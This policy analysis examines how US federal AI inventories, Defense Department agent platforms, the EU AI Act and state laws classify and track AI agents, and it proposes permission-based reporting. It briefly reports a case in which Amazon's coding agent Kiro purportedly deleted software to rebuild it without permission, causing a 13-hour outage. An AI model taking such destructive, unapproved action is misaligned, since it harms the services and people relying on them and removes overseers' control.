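A scripted workflow is harder to classify when it contains a small model. Suppose a script collects claim forms, a small model checks each scan for a signature, and a fixed rule closes the file if there is none. The workflow as a whole still counts as AI, because OMB excludes only systems that run on human-defined rules alone, and no model is too simple to count. An official could not justify leaving it off the list by arguing that the model only reads the scans and human-written rules do the rest. Vought also adopts a definition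 of "AI system" that includes AI "integrated into another system or agency business process".

The official has a better chance of limiting how much of the workflow counts. The memo applies to functionality that "implements or is reliant on AI". A closure relies on AI if the rule closes the file because the model found no signature, but not if a clerk checked for the signature and typed in the result. Even in the first case, the official could describe the use as "document reading" and leave out the closures. The entry would describe the model accurately, but readers would not learn from it that claimants could lose their place because of the model.

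A macro that records a clerk's clicks and replays them is not AI under the definition, because it only repeats an observed practice exactly. A fixed script written by a language model is harder to classify. People did not write its rules, so OMB's exclusion for "human-defined rules" does not obviously apply, but the finished script may do nothing that counts as AI under the statute. The memo does not address this case, which is likely to become common as employees ask chatbots to automate their work.

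The research exclusion can also keep an agent off the list. An agent that plans experiments for a laboratory might not need to be listed, no matter how independently it works.

### Agents at the Defense Department

The largest known group of AI agents in the US government belongs to the Defense Department, which does not submit an inventory. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a generative AI site called GenAI.mil. The site's Agent Designer tool, which runs on Google's Gemini, lets all 3 million of the department's personnel build agents without writing code and share them with colleagues, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

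In less than five weeks, Pentagon staff built over 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) also gave a figure of 100,000. The total later passed half a million, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One. The site itself, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in one week, Graham (2026) reported in September.

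Half a million agents is more than 130 times the number of entries in the civilian inventory, but an agent and an inventory entry are very different things. A session in the April figures means one person using one agent once, so the average agent had been used about 11 times. At about 180,000 sessions a week, each agent averaged fewer than two uses a week. Popular agents may account for thousands of sessions, so many of the others were probably experiments that their creators soon abandoned.

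Many of these agents also do ordinary office work. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular ones draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would require, and a person is supposed to review the draft. If such an agent changes nothing outside itself, NIST's request on agent security would not cover it. A civilian agency could probably report it under "first drafts" without giving it its own entry. Extending the inventory to the Defense Department under the current rules would so reveal far fewer than half a million agents.

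The Defense Department's reporting exemption still prevents outsiders from seeing which agents it has assessed as possibly high-impact. When GAO reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, it left the department out of the part that relied on inventories because of the exemption.

The agents have a security authorization that lets staff use them for unclassified work, and a department official told Breaking Defense that this authorization shows they meet "rigorous security controls". But Vought's memo treats the review of AI risks as separate from the authorization of information systems. An agent can protect its data and still leave an important warning out of a summary. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief AI officer at the Pentagon, said a test team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that incorporates AI, which suggests the methods were still being developed.

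Some military agents may fall outside the memo entirely. A task force at Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). This plan doesn't prove that the agents are in use. If the Army does use them as part of a national security system, neither the inventory nor the high-impact practices will apply, though other defense policies will.

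### Agents on the consolidated list

Civilian agencies can leave some agents out of the individual entries through consolidated reporting. OMB's 20 common purposes describe what AI is for, with no mention of how independently it works. The same description can therefore fit an assistant that makes suggestions and an agent that acts:

| Purpose on OMB's list | What an assistant might do | What an agent might do |
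|---|---|---|
| Generating code | Suggest a function | Write, test and install a change |
| Booking travel accommodation | List suitable hotels | Reserve a room and rebook if the trip changes |
| Managing or implementing security controls | Flag a suspicious laptop | Disconnect it from the network |
| Managing help desk tickets | Sort them by urgency | Reset a password and close the ticket |
| Managing social media posts | Suggest a time to publish | Publish the post |

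Some of these actions, such as installing code, go beyond the literal meaning of "generating code". Breaking Defense recounts a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start over. The agent did not need a person's permission, and the result was a 13-hour outage. A careful official would give an agent with such powers its own entry, because the agency would be using it to run a service as well as to write code, but an official who reads only the words "generating code" could just tick the box.

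OMB's reason for the consolidated list is that off-the-shelf products are too numerous to describe one by one. That reason fits a standard coding assistant better than an agent that an agency has built for its own systems. But the instructions do not clearly limit the 20 purposes to unmodified products, and an agent that an employee builds inside a commercial tool is partly off-the-shelf and partly custom.

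Some agencies publish a little more than a yes or no. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to a separate spreadsheet with estimated license counts for each category of common use. Readers can tell from these counts roughly how many people have access to a tool, but not whether the coding tools can install the code they write.

High-impact AI needs its own entry even if it matches one of the 20 purposes on the consolidated list. Government Executive names "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement" among the Department of Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses. The name suggests software that looks for unusual behavior on a network and responds without waiting for a person. Managing security controls is on the consolidated list, but the department still gave the tool its own entry and labeled it high-impact.

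This shows that the rules can cover automated action inside a routine security product. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the tool may combine a detection model with fixed responses, which would not make it an agent under NIST's description. Veterans Affairs also labels well over half of its uses high-impact, so a department that uses the label sparingly might not have given it to the same software.

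### One agent, many jobs

An inventory of use cases works best when each tool has one job. A general agent might answer an employee's email, compare contractors' bids and check a job applicant's references. OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario", so these are arguably three uses with different risks. But an agency could instead write a single entry for "general office agent" and describe it as a way to save time.

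Office assistants already show how loosely inventory entries correspond to products. In the 2025 inventory, 102 entries involved some version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive. More than three-quarters of the large agencies have each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so 102 entries cannot describe everything people do with these tools. The inventory shouldn't try to, because a list of how each employee uses them would be useless.

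The problem is greater when employees build their own agents. Suppose a department lists its agent-building tool once, and employees then create 400 agents with it. If 399 of them format documents and one screens job applicants, the single entry fairly describes nearly all of them, but the applicant-screening agent is a separate scenario and may be high-impact. The department's chief AI officer can't classify that agent without knowing it exists. OMB's form has no field for whether employees can build new agents with a listed tool, or how many they have built.

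Some officials are trying to keep track of agents and other AI as staff deploy them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was building infrastructure to apply data and spending rules to AI deployments. Without it, he said, the task would be "like herding cats". He also said staff had moved within a year from using AI for personal productivity to "purpose-built applications". Such applications are more likely to need their own inventory entries, so an entry for the platform alone that was adequate in 2025 may not be in 2026.

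### When many small steps add up to a decision

An agent also makes the principal-basis test harder to apply, because it may produce dozens of outputs before anyone is affected. When it handles a claim, it might match an address, extract a date, choose which records to request, write a summary and recommend a result. An official could review each output separately and find that none is a principal basis for the decision, even though together they may determine it.

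Vought's memo gives this narrow approach some support, since it tells agencies to evaluate "the AI's specific output". But the test covers "decisions or actions", and each inventory entry covers a whole scenario, so it makes more sense to ask what the complete sequence does to the claimant. An agency that tested each step alone could also easily overestimate the agent's reliability. If an agent takes 12 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all 12 right in only about 78% of claims.

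OPM's August 2026 hiring advice also favors looking at the whole process. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal," meaning that an agency should identify where the justification for a decision actually comes from. An AI output can be a principal basis even if a person formally approves the result. OPM developed this reading in consultation with OMB, but it is about hiring and is not an official OMB ruling, so an official who runs a benefits agent does not have to follow it.

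Agents that act are in one respect easier to identify as high-impact than tools that advise. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology observed that agencies have often treated AI as not high-impact if it does not directly make a decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That reasoning does not apply to an agent that closes a claim by itself, because the agent makes the decision. Agents that do nearly all the work but leave the final approval to a person are therefore the most likely to escape the label.

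Agencies may also make the opposite mistake of labeling an agent high-impact just because it works near an important decision, as OPM found in hiring.

### An agent in a benefits office

Suppose a civilian benefits agency has fully deployed an agent built on a language model. The agent reads new claims, requests missing records from employers and doctors, and drafts decisions for caseworkers. If a file is still incomplete after 30 days, the agent closes it, and the claimant has to apply again.

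This agent needs its own entry because none of the 20 common purposes covers closing claims. It is also high-impact, because a closure affects someone's access to a government program and is based only on the agent's finding that the file is incomplete. The seven minimum practices therefore apply.

Each row below changes one feature of the original agent and leaves the rest the same, except where the row says otherwise:

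| Change | Own entry in the inventory? | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed script, with no AI, does all the work | No | No |
| A small model finds missing documents and a script closes the files | Yes | Yes |
| The Defense Department runs the agent | No | Yes, unless it is part of a national security system |
| A caseworker examines each incomplete file before deciding whether to close it | Yes | Probably not, if caseworkers also review the drafts properly |
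| A caseworker approves a list of closures without opening the files | Yes | Yes under OPM's reasoning, but the agency may decide otherwise |
| The agent only drafts decisions, and caseworkers check the full record | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| The agency runs the agent as a limited pilot | Yes | Yes, but the pilot may be exempt from the practices |
| A caseworker builds the agent with an agency-wide tool | Yes, but the agency may list only the tool | Yes |

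A script that closes every file with a blank box after 30 days could cut off the same claimants as the agent, but the agency would not have to list it in the inventory. The agency would have to list the process if it added even a small model to look for missing documents.

Whether the agent is labeled high-impact depends most on human review. In its advice on hiring files, which is a close comparison, OPM accepts AI that looks for missing documents if an official checks the source documents before acting on any flag that could remove a candidate. By the same standard, the benefits agency could treat its agent as not high-impact if caseworkers examined each file. If they only approved the agent's list, the agent's finding would still be the basis for every closure.

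An agent that only drafts decisions can be left out of the individual entries, because "generating first drafts of documents" is on the consolidated list. That is defensible if caseworkers reach their own conclusions from the record. But if they become busy and start signing the drafts after a glance, the drafts become a principal basis for the decisions under OPM's reasoning. That makes the use high-impact, so the agency should give the agent its own entry. A technical review wouldn't reveal the change, because the software is the same.

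OPM expects the official, here the caseworker, to review the entire package, but the agent requests the records and so determines what the package contains. If the agent never requests the pay records from a former employer that prove a claimant is eligible, even a caseworker who reads every page could wrongly reject the claim. An agency that wants to rely on human review would also have to check what the agent failed to request.

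Running the agent as a pilot changes the checks on it more than it changes its inventory entry. Claimants could lose their files even during a certified pilot, and the public entry might not include anything about testing or appeals.

### Does a person remain in charge?

Many of these classifications depend on an agency's claim that a person checks the agent's work. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reported. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

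Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person in the loop only if the agency had a good risk-management framework, had analyzed its networks and had isolated the outward-facing part of them. Continuous monitoring would replace approval of each action. Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and favored keeping people in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security.

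Both men work in IT, and Rojas was not describing how USDA handles benefit claims. But his remark suggests testing any agency's claim of human review by comparing the number of decisions with the staff time available. If the benefits office gives a caseworker one hour to approve 200 closures, she has 18 seconds for each. She can't read a file in that time, so the office should not use her approval as a reason to remove the high-impact label.

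OPM's memo has a similar effect for hiring. If officials approve AI outputs without independently reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact despite "the nominal review step". OPM's sample paperwork also commits an agency to revisit its decision if an audit shows the review isn't working as documented. An agency that no longer has enough staff to review an agent's work would therefore lose its main argument for not labeling the agent high-impact.

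The agency would not necessarily have to switch the agent off. Vought's memo requires human oversight that suits the use, but does not require a person to approve every action. It gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for human approval would be impracticable. The agency must still work out suitable oversight for such a mechanism. That reasoning could cover an automatic response to a network attack, but not closing a benefit claim after 30 days, which is not urgent enough to rule out a human check.

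The inventory gives outsiders almost no way to check whether staff really review an agent's proposals. It has no field for how many decisions an agent handles, how long staff spend on each one or how often they reject its proposals. For high-impact uses in full operation, the form includes questions about operator training and a fail-safe, but Brookings found that most of these uses lacked at least some of the required risk information. For agents that the agency considers not high-impact, the form has no questions about oversight.

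### Agents that change between inventories

Agents can also spread much faster than the yearly inventory can record them. Defense personnel built more than 40,000 agents in the first week of Agent Designer, according to Defense One. If a civilian agency had released a similar tool in March 2026, after the 2025 inventory's deadlines, the agency could have waited until the next annual inventory to report it, because updates between inventories are generally voluntary.

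Some agencies update their lists between rounds, as the EPA did in spring 2026. But an agent that an office created in January and abandoned by October might never appear, because the agency would have no earlier entry to mark as retired.

An agency can also give an agent new powers without renaming it. Suppose the benefits agent starts as a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions, and six months later the agency lets it close files. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" covers this change if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. The memo requires impact assessments to include plans for reassessing AI after significant modifications, but it requires those assessments only for high-impact AI. The chatbot probably had no assessment, so letting it close files would not automatically trigger a reassessment. A chief AI officer can revisit the high-impact label at any time,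 but only if someone reports the change.

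## Do the EU AI Act and US state laws cover AI agents?

Nearly all AI agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but that alone brings few duties. Heavier duties apply mainly when an agent's intended purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, so a simple agent can face stricter rules than a powerful one. Whether US state and city laws cover an agent depends mostly on how much its output counts in a decision, as in the federal principal-basis test.

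The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. An agent usually combines such a model with an interface and other software, which makes the whole an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

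Some of the Act's rules already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and developers may need to build in safeguards to stop an agent from engaging in them. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that they cover even agents that are not high-risk. For example, an agent that emails benefit claimants to request missing records would have to make clear that it is AI.

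The developer of the model inside the agent has other duties. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer must then manage those risks, including those that arise when customers build agents with the model. But the public does not learn through these duties which government offices have built such agents.

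### When is an agent high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as some medical software does. Otherwise, its intended purpose must match a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential public services. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents help determine the intended purpose.

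The criteria for high risk don't include how much an agent can do on its own. The high-risk rules would normally cover a simple tool that ranks applicants for social housing, but not a coding agent with permission to delete an office's software.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. This explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A benefits office could not avoid the rules by splitting address matching, record requests and recommendations into separate modules and arguing that each is minor. US agencies have more room to make that argument under OMB's memo.

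Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the Annex III list. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what the system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI's task is minor enough for an exemption.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

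### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing a text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
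4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the relevant law.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or health.

An agent that "sorts benefit claims" could be doing several different things, and the draft guidelines would classify them differently:

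| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends each claim to the responsible office | Outside Annex III | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Puts attached documents into fixed folders | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Summarizes medical reports that an official must also review | Exempt | Narrow, preparatory task |
| Flags possible fraud for an official to investigate | High-risk | A flag can delay or suspend a benefit |
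| Ranks claims by eligibility and urgency | High-risk | The ranking affects who gets help, and when |
| Recommends approval or refusal | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |

The folder example comes from a passage on visa files, and the others from passages on public benefits.

The draft is stricter on fraud than the US principal-basis test, which may not cover a score that only sets the order in which an investigator reviews cases. The Commission would class such a tool as high-risk even if a person takes over every flagged case.

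The boundary is harder to apply to a system that can do many things. The Commission would exempt a chatbot that gives a caseworker facts from a file, such as the applicant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility. A caseworker could ask a general agent both kinds of question.

An AI system that flags an incomplete benefit claim so that the applicant can correct it could be exempt. If an agent closes the claim instead, it has in effect denied the benefit, and the exemption should not apply.

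### A general office agent that starts ranking claims

Suppose a company sells an agent for email, documents and routine office work. A public benefits agency in the EU buys it to handle correspondence, then later uses it to rank claims by eligibility and urgency, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Act places most duties on the provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, the organization that uses it. Whether the company or the agency counts as the provider here depends on what the company told its customers.

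If the company promoted the agent for general use and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The company would be the provider, and the benefits agency would be the deployer. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service would not prevent this classification if the company's advertising showed the agent ranking claims.

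If the company clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, the benefits agency becomes the provider when it changes the agent's purpose. Article 25 explicitly applies this rule to general-purpose systems. The agency then has duties written for software makers, including preparing technical documentation for an agent it did not build.

The agency may also struggle to get help from the company. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires a product's original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing when a customer has turned the product into a high-risk system. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers were not to make that change. Another clause requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers,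 which may give the benefits agency some leverage, though it is unclear how the two clauses interact.

Software companies therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, because a clear exclusion can spare them both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. If a caseworker builds a claim-ranking agent with an office-wide tool, the benefits agency could become a provider, with a provider's obligations, before its lawyers know the agent exists.

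### What the EU database will show

The EU database of high-risk systems is the Act's closest equivalent to an AI inventory. Under Article 49, which the legal website SpringLex reproduces, providers of Annex III systems must register themselves and their systems. A public authority that uses a high-risk system must also register that use. The benefits example could lead to four different results:

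| Situation | Provider | Who registers |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not exclude high-risk uses, and the agency ranks claims | Company | The company registers the agent, and the agency registers its use |
| The company excluded high-risk uses, and the agency ranks claims anyway | Agency | The agency registers both the system and its use |
| The company sells an exempt tool for summarizing claimants' medical reports | Company | The company registers the tool, but the agency need not register its use |
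| The agent only sends claims to the right office | Company | Nobody |

The database will therefore show that an exempt tool exists but not which public bodies use it. Consolidated reporting in the US, by contrast, shows which agencies use AI for summaries but does not describe each use.

Some high-risk systems will also be hidden from the public. Registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally.

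The Commission had proposed that providers no longer register exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council restored the duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. They did shorten the form by deleting points 7 and 9 from the list of required information. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a copy of the earlier list, shows that these points were a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the countries where it is available.

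Readers will still be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not its reasoning. The provider must keep its full assessment and give it to the authorities on request. US agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary when they rebut the high-impact presumption.

It is unclear whether the duty to register has already begun. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but the duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as formally applicable since August 2, 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that determine whether a system is high-risk, so it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before those rules apply.

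### Later deadlines

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Parliament and the Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

Public bodies may have much longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the duties begin, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A benefits agency that starts ranking claims with an agent in 2026 might therefore have more than three years before it has to meet the duties. A significant design change after December 2027 would end the grace period early, but it is unclear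 whether giving the agent a new permission, such as the power to close files, would count as one.

For now, a US civilian agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims has more AI-specific duties than its EU counterpart, because the federal deadline for high-impact AI passed in April 2026. However, EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Omnibus also adds "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The list does not define the term or create new requirements for agents. It places agentic AI among emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", although most agents are generative and generative AI has its own code. Officials face a similar problem when they fill in the single classification field in the US inventory. The codes would not affect the claim-ranking agent,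 because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessment. The provider of a benefits system assesses it internally.

Which authority supervises an agent depends on who built it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over most agents whose model and software come from the same company or corporate group. It can demand access to these agents and fine their providers. National authorities still supervise a benefits agency that only uses such an agent, or one that becomes a provider by repurposing another company's product.

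### Is the Act suited to agents?

Researchers generally accept that the Act applies to agents, but they disagree about how well its rules fit. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet presented the findings of *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report he wrote with Amin Oueslati for the nonprofit The Future Society. He described agents as general-purpose models with added scaffolding, so the Act imposes requirements on both the model and the agent system. The report links practical safeguards to particular articles of the Act and assigns special responsibility to model developers because of their expertise and resources.

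*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) builds on that report and is more critical of the Act. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider sets in advance, but buyers of a general agent often decide later what to use it for. It was also unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status just by describing a harmless purpose, or whether authorities could consider how customers actually used the agent. The paper supports the Commission's position that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses.

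That position removes the advantage of staying silent about foreseeable uses. It is less effective against a company that writes careful exclusions, because the duties then pass to a customer that may be poorly equipped to carry them out.

Better classification would not solve every problem. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati discuss harm that comes from interactions between agents when no single output is harmful. For example, a benefits agent might ask an employer's agent for pay records, the employer's agent might discard the request as spam, and the claimant might lose the benefit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recognizes this kind of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati found no guidance in it on how to reduce the risk or whether model developers are responsible for it.

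The Association for Computing Machinery's European policy committee also considers current EU rules insufficient for agentic AI, although it calls the Act a strong foundation. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) reports that the committee wants continuous and dynamic oversight. The case for this is stronger for agents than for a fixed scoring model, because an office can give an agent new tools or permissions long after the provider has assessed it. The Commission has not ruled out further measures, and the AI Office is monitoring agents and has sought contractors to evaluate their safety and security.

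### How much must an output count in US state and city law?

The following state and city rules are aimed mainly at businesses, so they do not determine what goes into a government inventory. But they show how much coverage can change depending on how strongly an output must influence a decision for a rule to apply.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and the employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

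California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which the state approved in September 2025, are narrower in this respect. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A decision falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. An earlier draft would also have covered outputs that were a key factor in a person's decision. Businesses that already use covered technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on notices, opt-outs and access to information. These regulations are separate from California's inventory of its own agencies' systems.

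Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on May 14, 2026, covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The National Law Review says this means playing a meaningful role in the decision, which is a lower threshold than California's. The areas covered include employment, housing, lending, health care and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

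Colorado's new law also imposes fewer requirements on the companies it covers. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. It focuses on transparency, including disclosures when someone gets an adverse outcome. The law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an adverse outcome is a decision that materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but that depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

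Suppose an agent does the ranking in the earlier example of 500 job applicants. In one version, a recruiter reads only the top 20 files. In the other, the recruiter carefully reads all 500 and gives the ranking the same weight as four other criteria. The likely results are:

| Rule | Recruiter reads the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered |
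| Colorado | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

The EU result stays the same because ranking candidates is a listed use, and evaluating them individually is profiling, which rules out the exemption. In New York and California, coverage depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking, which outsiders can rarely see.

### What happened when New York employers judged their own coverage

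New York's experience shows how hard it is to enforce a test like this. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents Local Law 144 requires. They found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the output never outweighed their other criteria. Because employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them, an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no documents is violating it. Wright and colleagues called this result "null compliance".

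They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to conclude the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not determine how often that happened.

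In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools. So few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, since applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know an employer used.

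The EU exemption also relies on self-assessment, but a provider claiming the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A New York employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to file anything, and neither does an EU provider that decides its agent falls outside Annex III altogether. A claim-ranking agent sold as general office software could therefore be missing from the database.

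## What changes would keep agents in view, and what would they cost?

Lawmakers and officials who want to track agents can change the test that triggers extra checks, the questions on the inventory form, or the people who verify the answers. In its April retrospective on M-25-21, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) concluded that inconsistent reporting, missing details and unclear risk classifications make it hard to assess the effects of federal AI.

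The most detailed reform proposal is the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have required a public "AI governance charter" for many federal AI systems, covering their purpose, testing, data and role in decisions. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced it with cosponsors from both parties, and the committee approved it 36 to 3, but it lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

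### Asking whether AI is part of the decision

The bill came close to Sorelle Friedler's test of whether AI is part of the decision process at all, because it separated disclosure from the more expensive duties. An agency would have disclosed in a charter whether AI "informed, augmented, or assisted" any of its decisions. Notices and changes to the appeal process would have applied only if AI did so "substantively and meaningfully". An agency might have had to disclose a caseworker's search tool without having to change its appeal process.

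The bill's test for which systems needed a charter is also easier to apply than the principal-basis test. A system needed one if it was high-risk, or if it was trained on, used or produced records about individuals. The benefits agent described earlier reads claimants' files, so it would have needed a charter even if caseworkers made every decision. The bill would also have covered the Defense Department's systems, except those used only for research or in national security systems.

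If a wider test required agencies to apply the minimum practices to the 110 uses they presumed high-impact but then determined were not, the number of uses with mandatory checks would rise by a quarter, from 445 to 555. The increase could be larger, because agencies never marked some borderline uses as presumed high-impact.

Canada and California already have tests of this kind, but their lists still had large gaps. Broader wording makes an omission harder to defend, but only once someone notices it.

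The test should also cover actions, because a coding agent that can delete an agency's database may play no part in any decision about a person. The current US test covers "decisions or actions", and a replacement that mentioned only decisions would be worse at covering agents.

### One agent on two forms

The current inventory form has no field for what an agent is allowed to do. For the benefits agent that closes incomplete files, an accurate entry might include these answers, using fields from OMB's form:

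| Current field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Use case name | Claims assistant |
| Stage of development | Deployed |
| High-impact? | Yes |
| AI classification | Agentic AI |
| Problem to solve | Backlog of incomplete claims |
| Outputs | Record requests, draft decisions and case status updates |
| Authorization to operate? | Yes, as part of the claims system |
| Personal information? | Yes |
| Fail-safe? | Yes |
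| Appeal process? | Yes |

Only the phrase "case status updates" hints that the agent can close someone's claim. A form based on permissions would make this much clearer:

| Proposed field | Answer |
|---|---|
| May read | Claim files, and records from employers and doctors |
| May change | Case status, including closing a claim; cannot change payments |
| May spend | Up to $30 per claim on fees for medical records |
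| May send | Record requests, and closure notices to claimants |
| Needs approval for | Eligibility decisions only |
| Who can stop it | The claims office's duty manager, who can also reopen files |
| Who can extend its permissions | The head of claims systems |
| Last change in permissions | March 2, 2026: gained the power to close claims |

Someone at the agency should already know most of these answers, because an administrator has to give the agent access to each system. If the eight fields took two hours per entry, completing them for all 3,611 entries would take about 7,200 hours, or three and a half staff-years across the government. Keeping the answers accurate would take more time.

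The burden would also grow quickly if every employee-built agent needed an entry. OMB could limit the new fields to agents that can change, spend or send something outside their user's own files. That would exempt hundreds of agents that only format documents. But it would also exempt an agent that only ranks job applicants, so OMB would still need a test for whether an agent influences decisions.

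The bill would have required each charter to name an official responsible for the system's outputs and one responsible for its maintenance, who could be the same person. On the current form, agencies have to give only an email address, which they may replace in the public version with a general inquiries address.

No government register appears to collect permissions in this way yet, so there is no evidence on how reliably officials would fill in the fields.

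### Would publishing permissions help attackers?

A public list of what agents can do might help criminals choose targets. Someone who learned that the benefits agent pays fees of up to $30 without approval could send it thousands of fake $29 invoices.

Agencies can reduce this risk by withholding only the sensitive details, as the rules already require. The benefits agency could disclose what matters most to claimants, which is that its agent pays small fees and closes claims without approval. It could give the spending limit and system names only to OMB.

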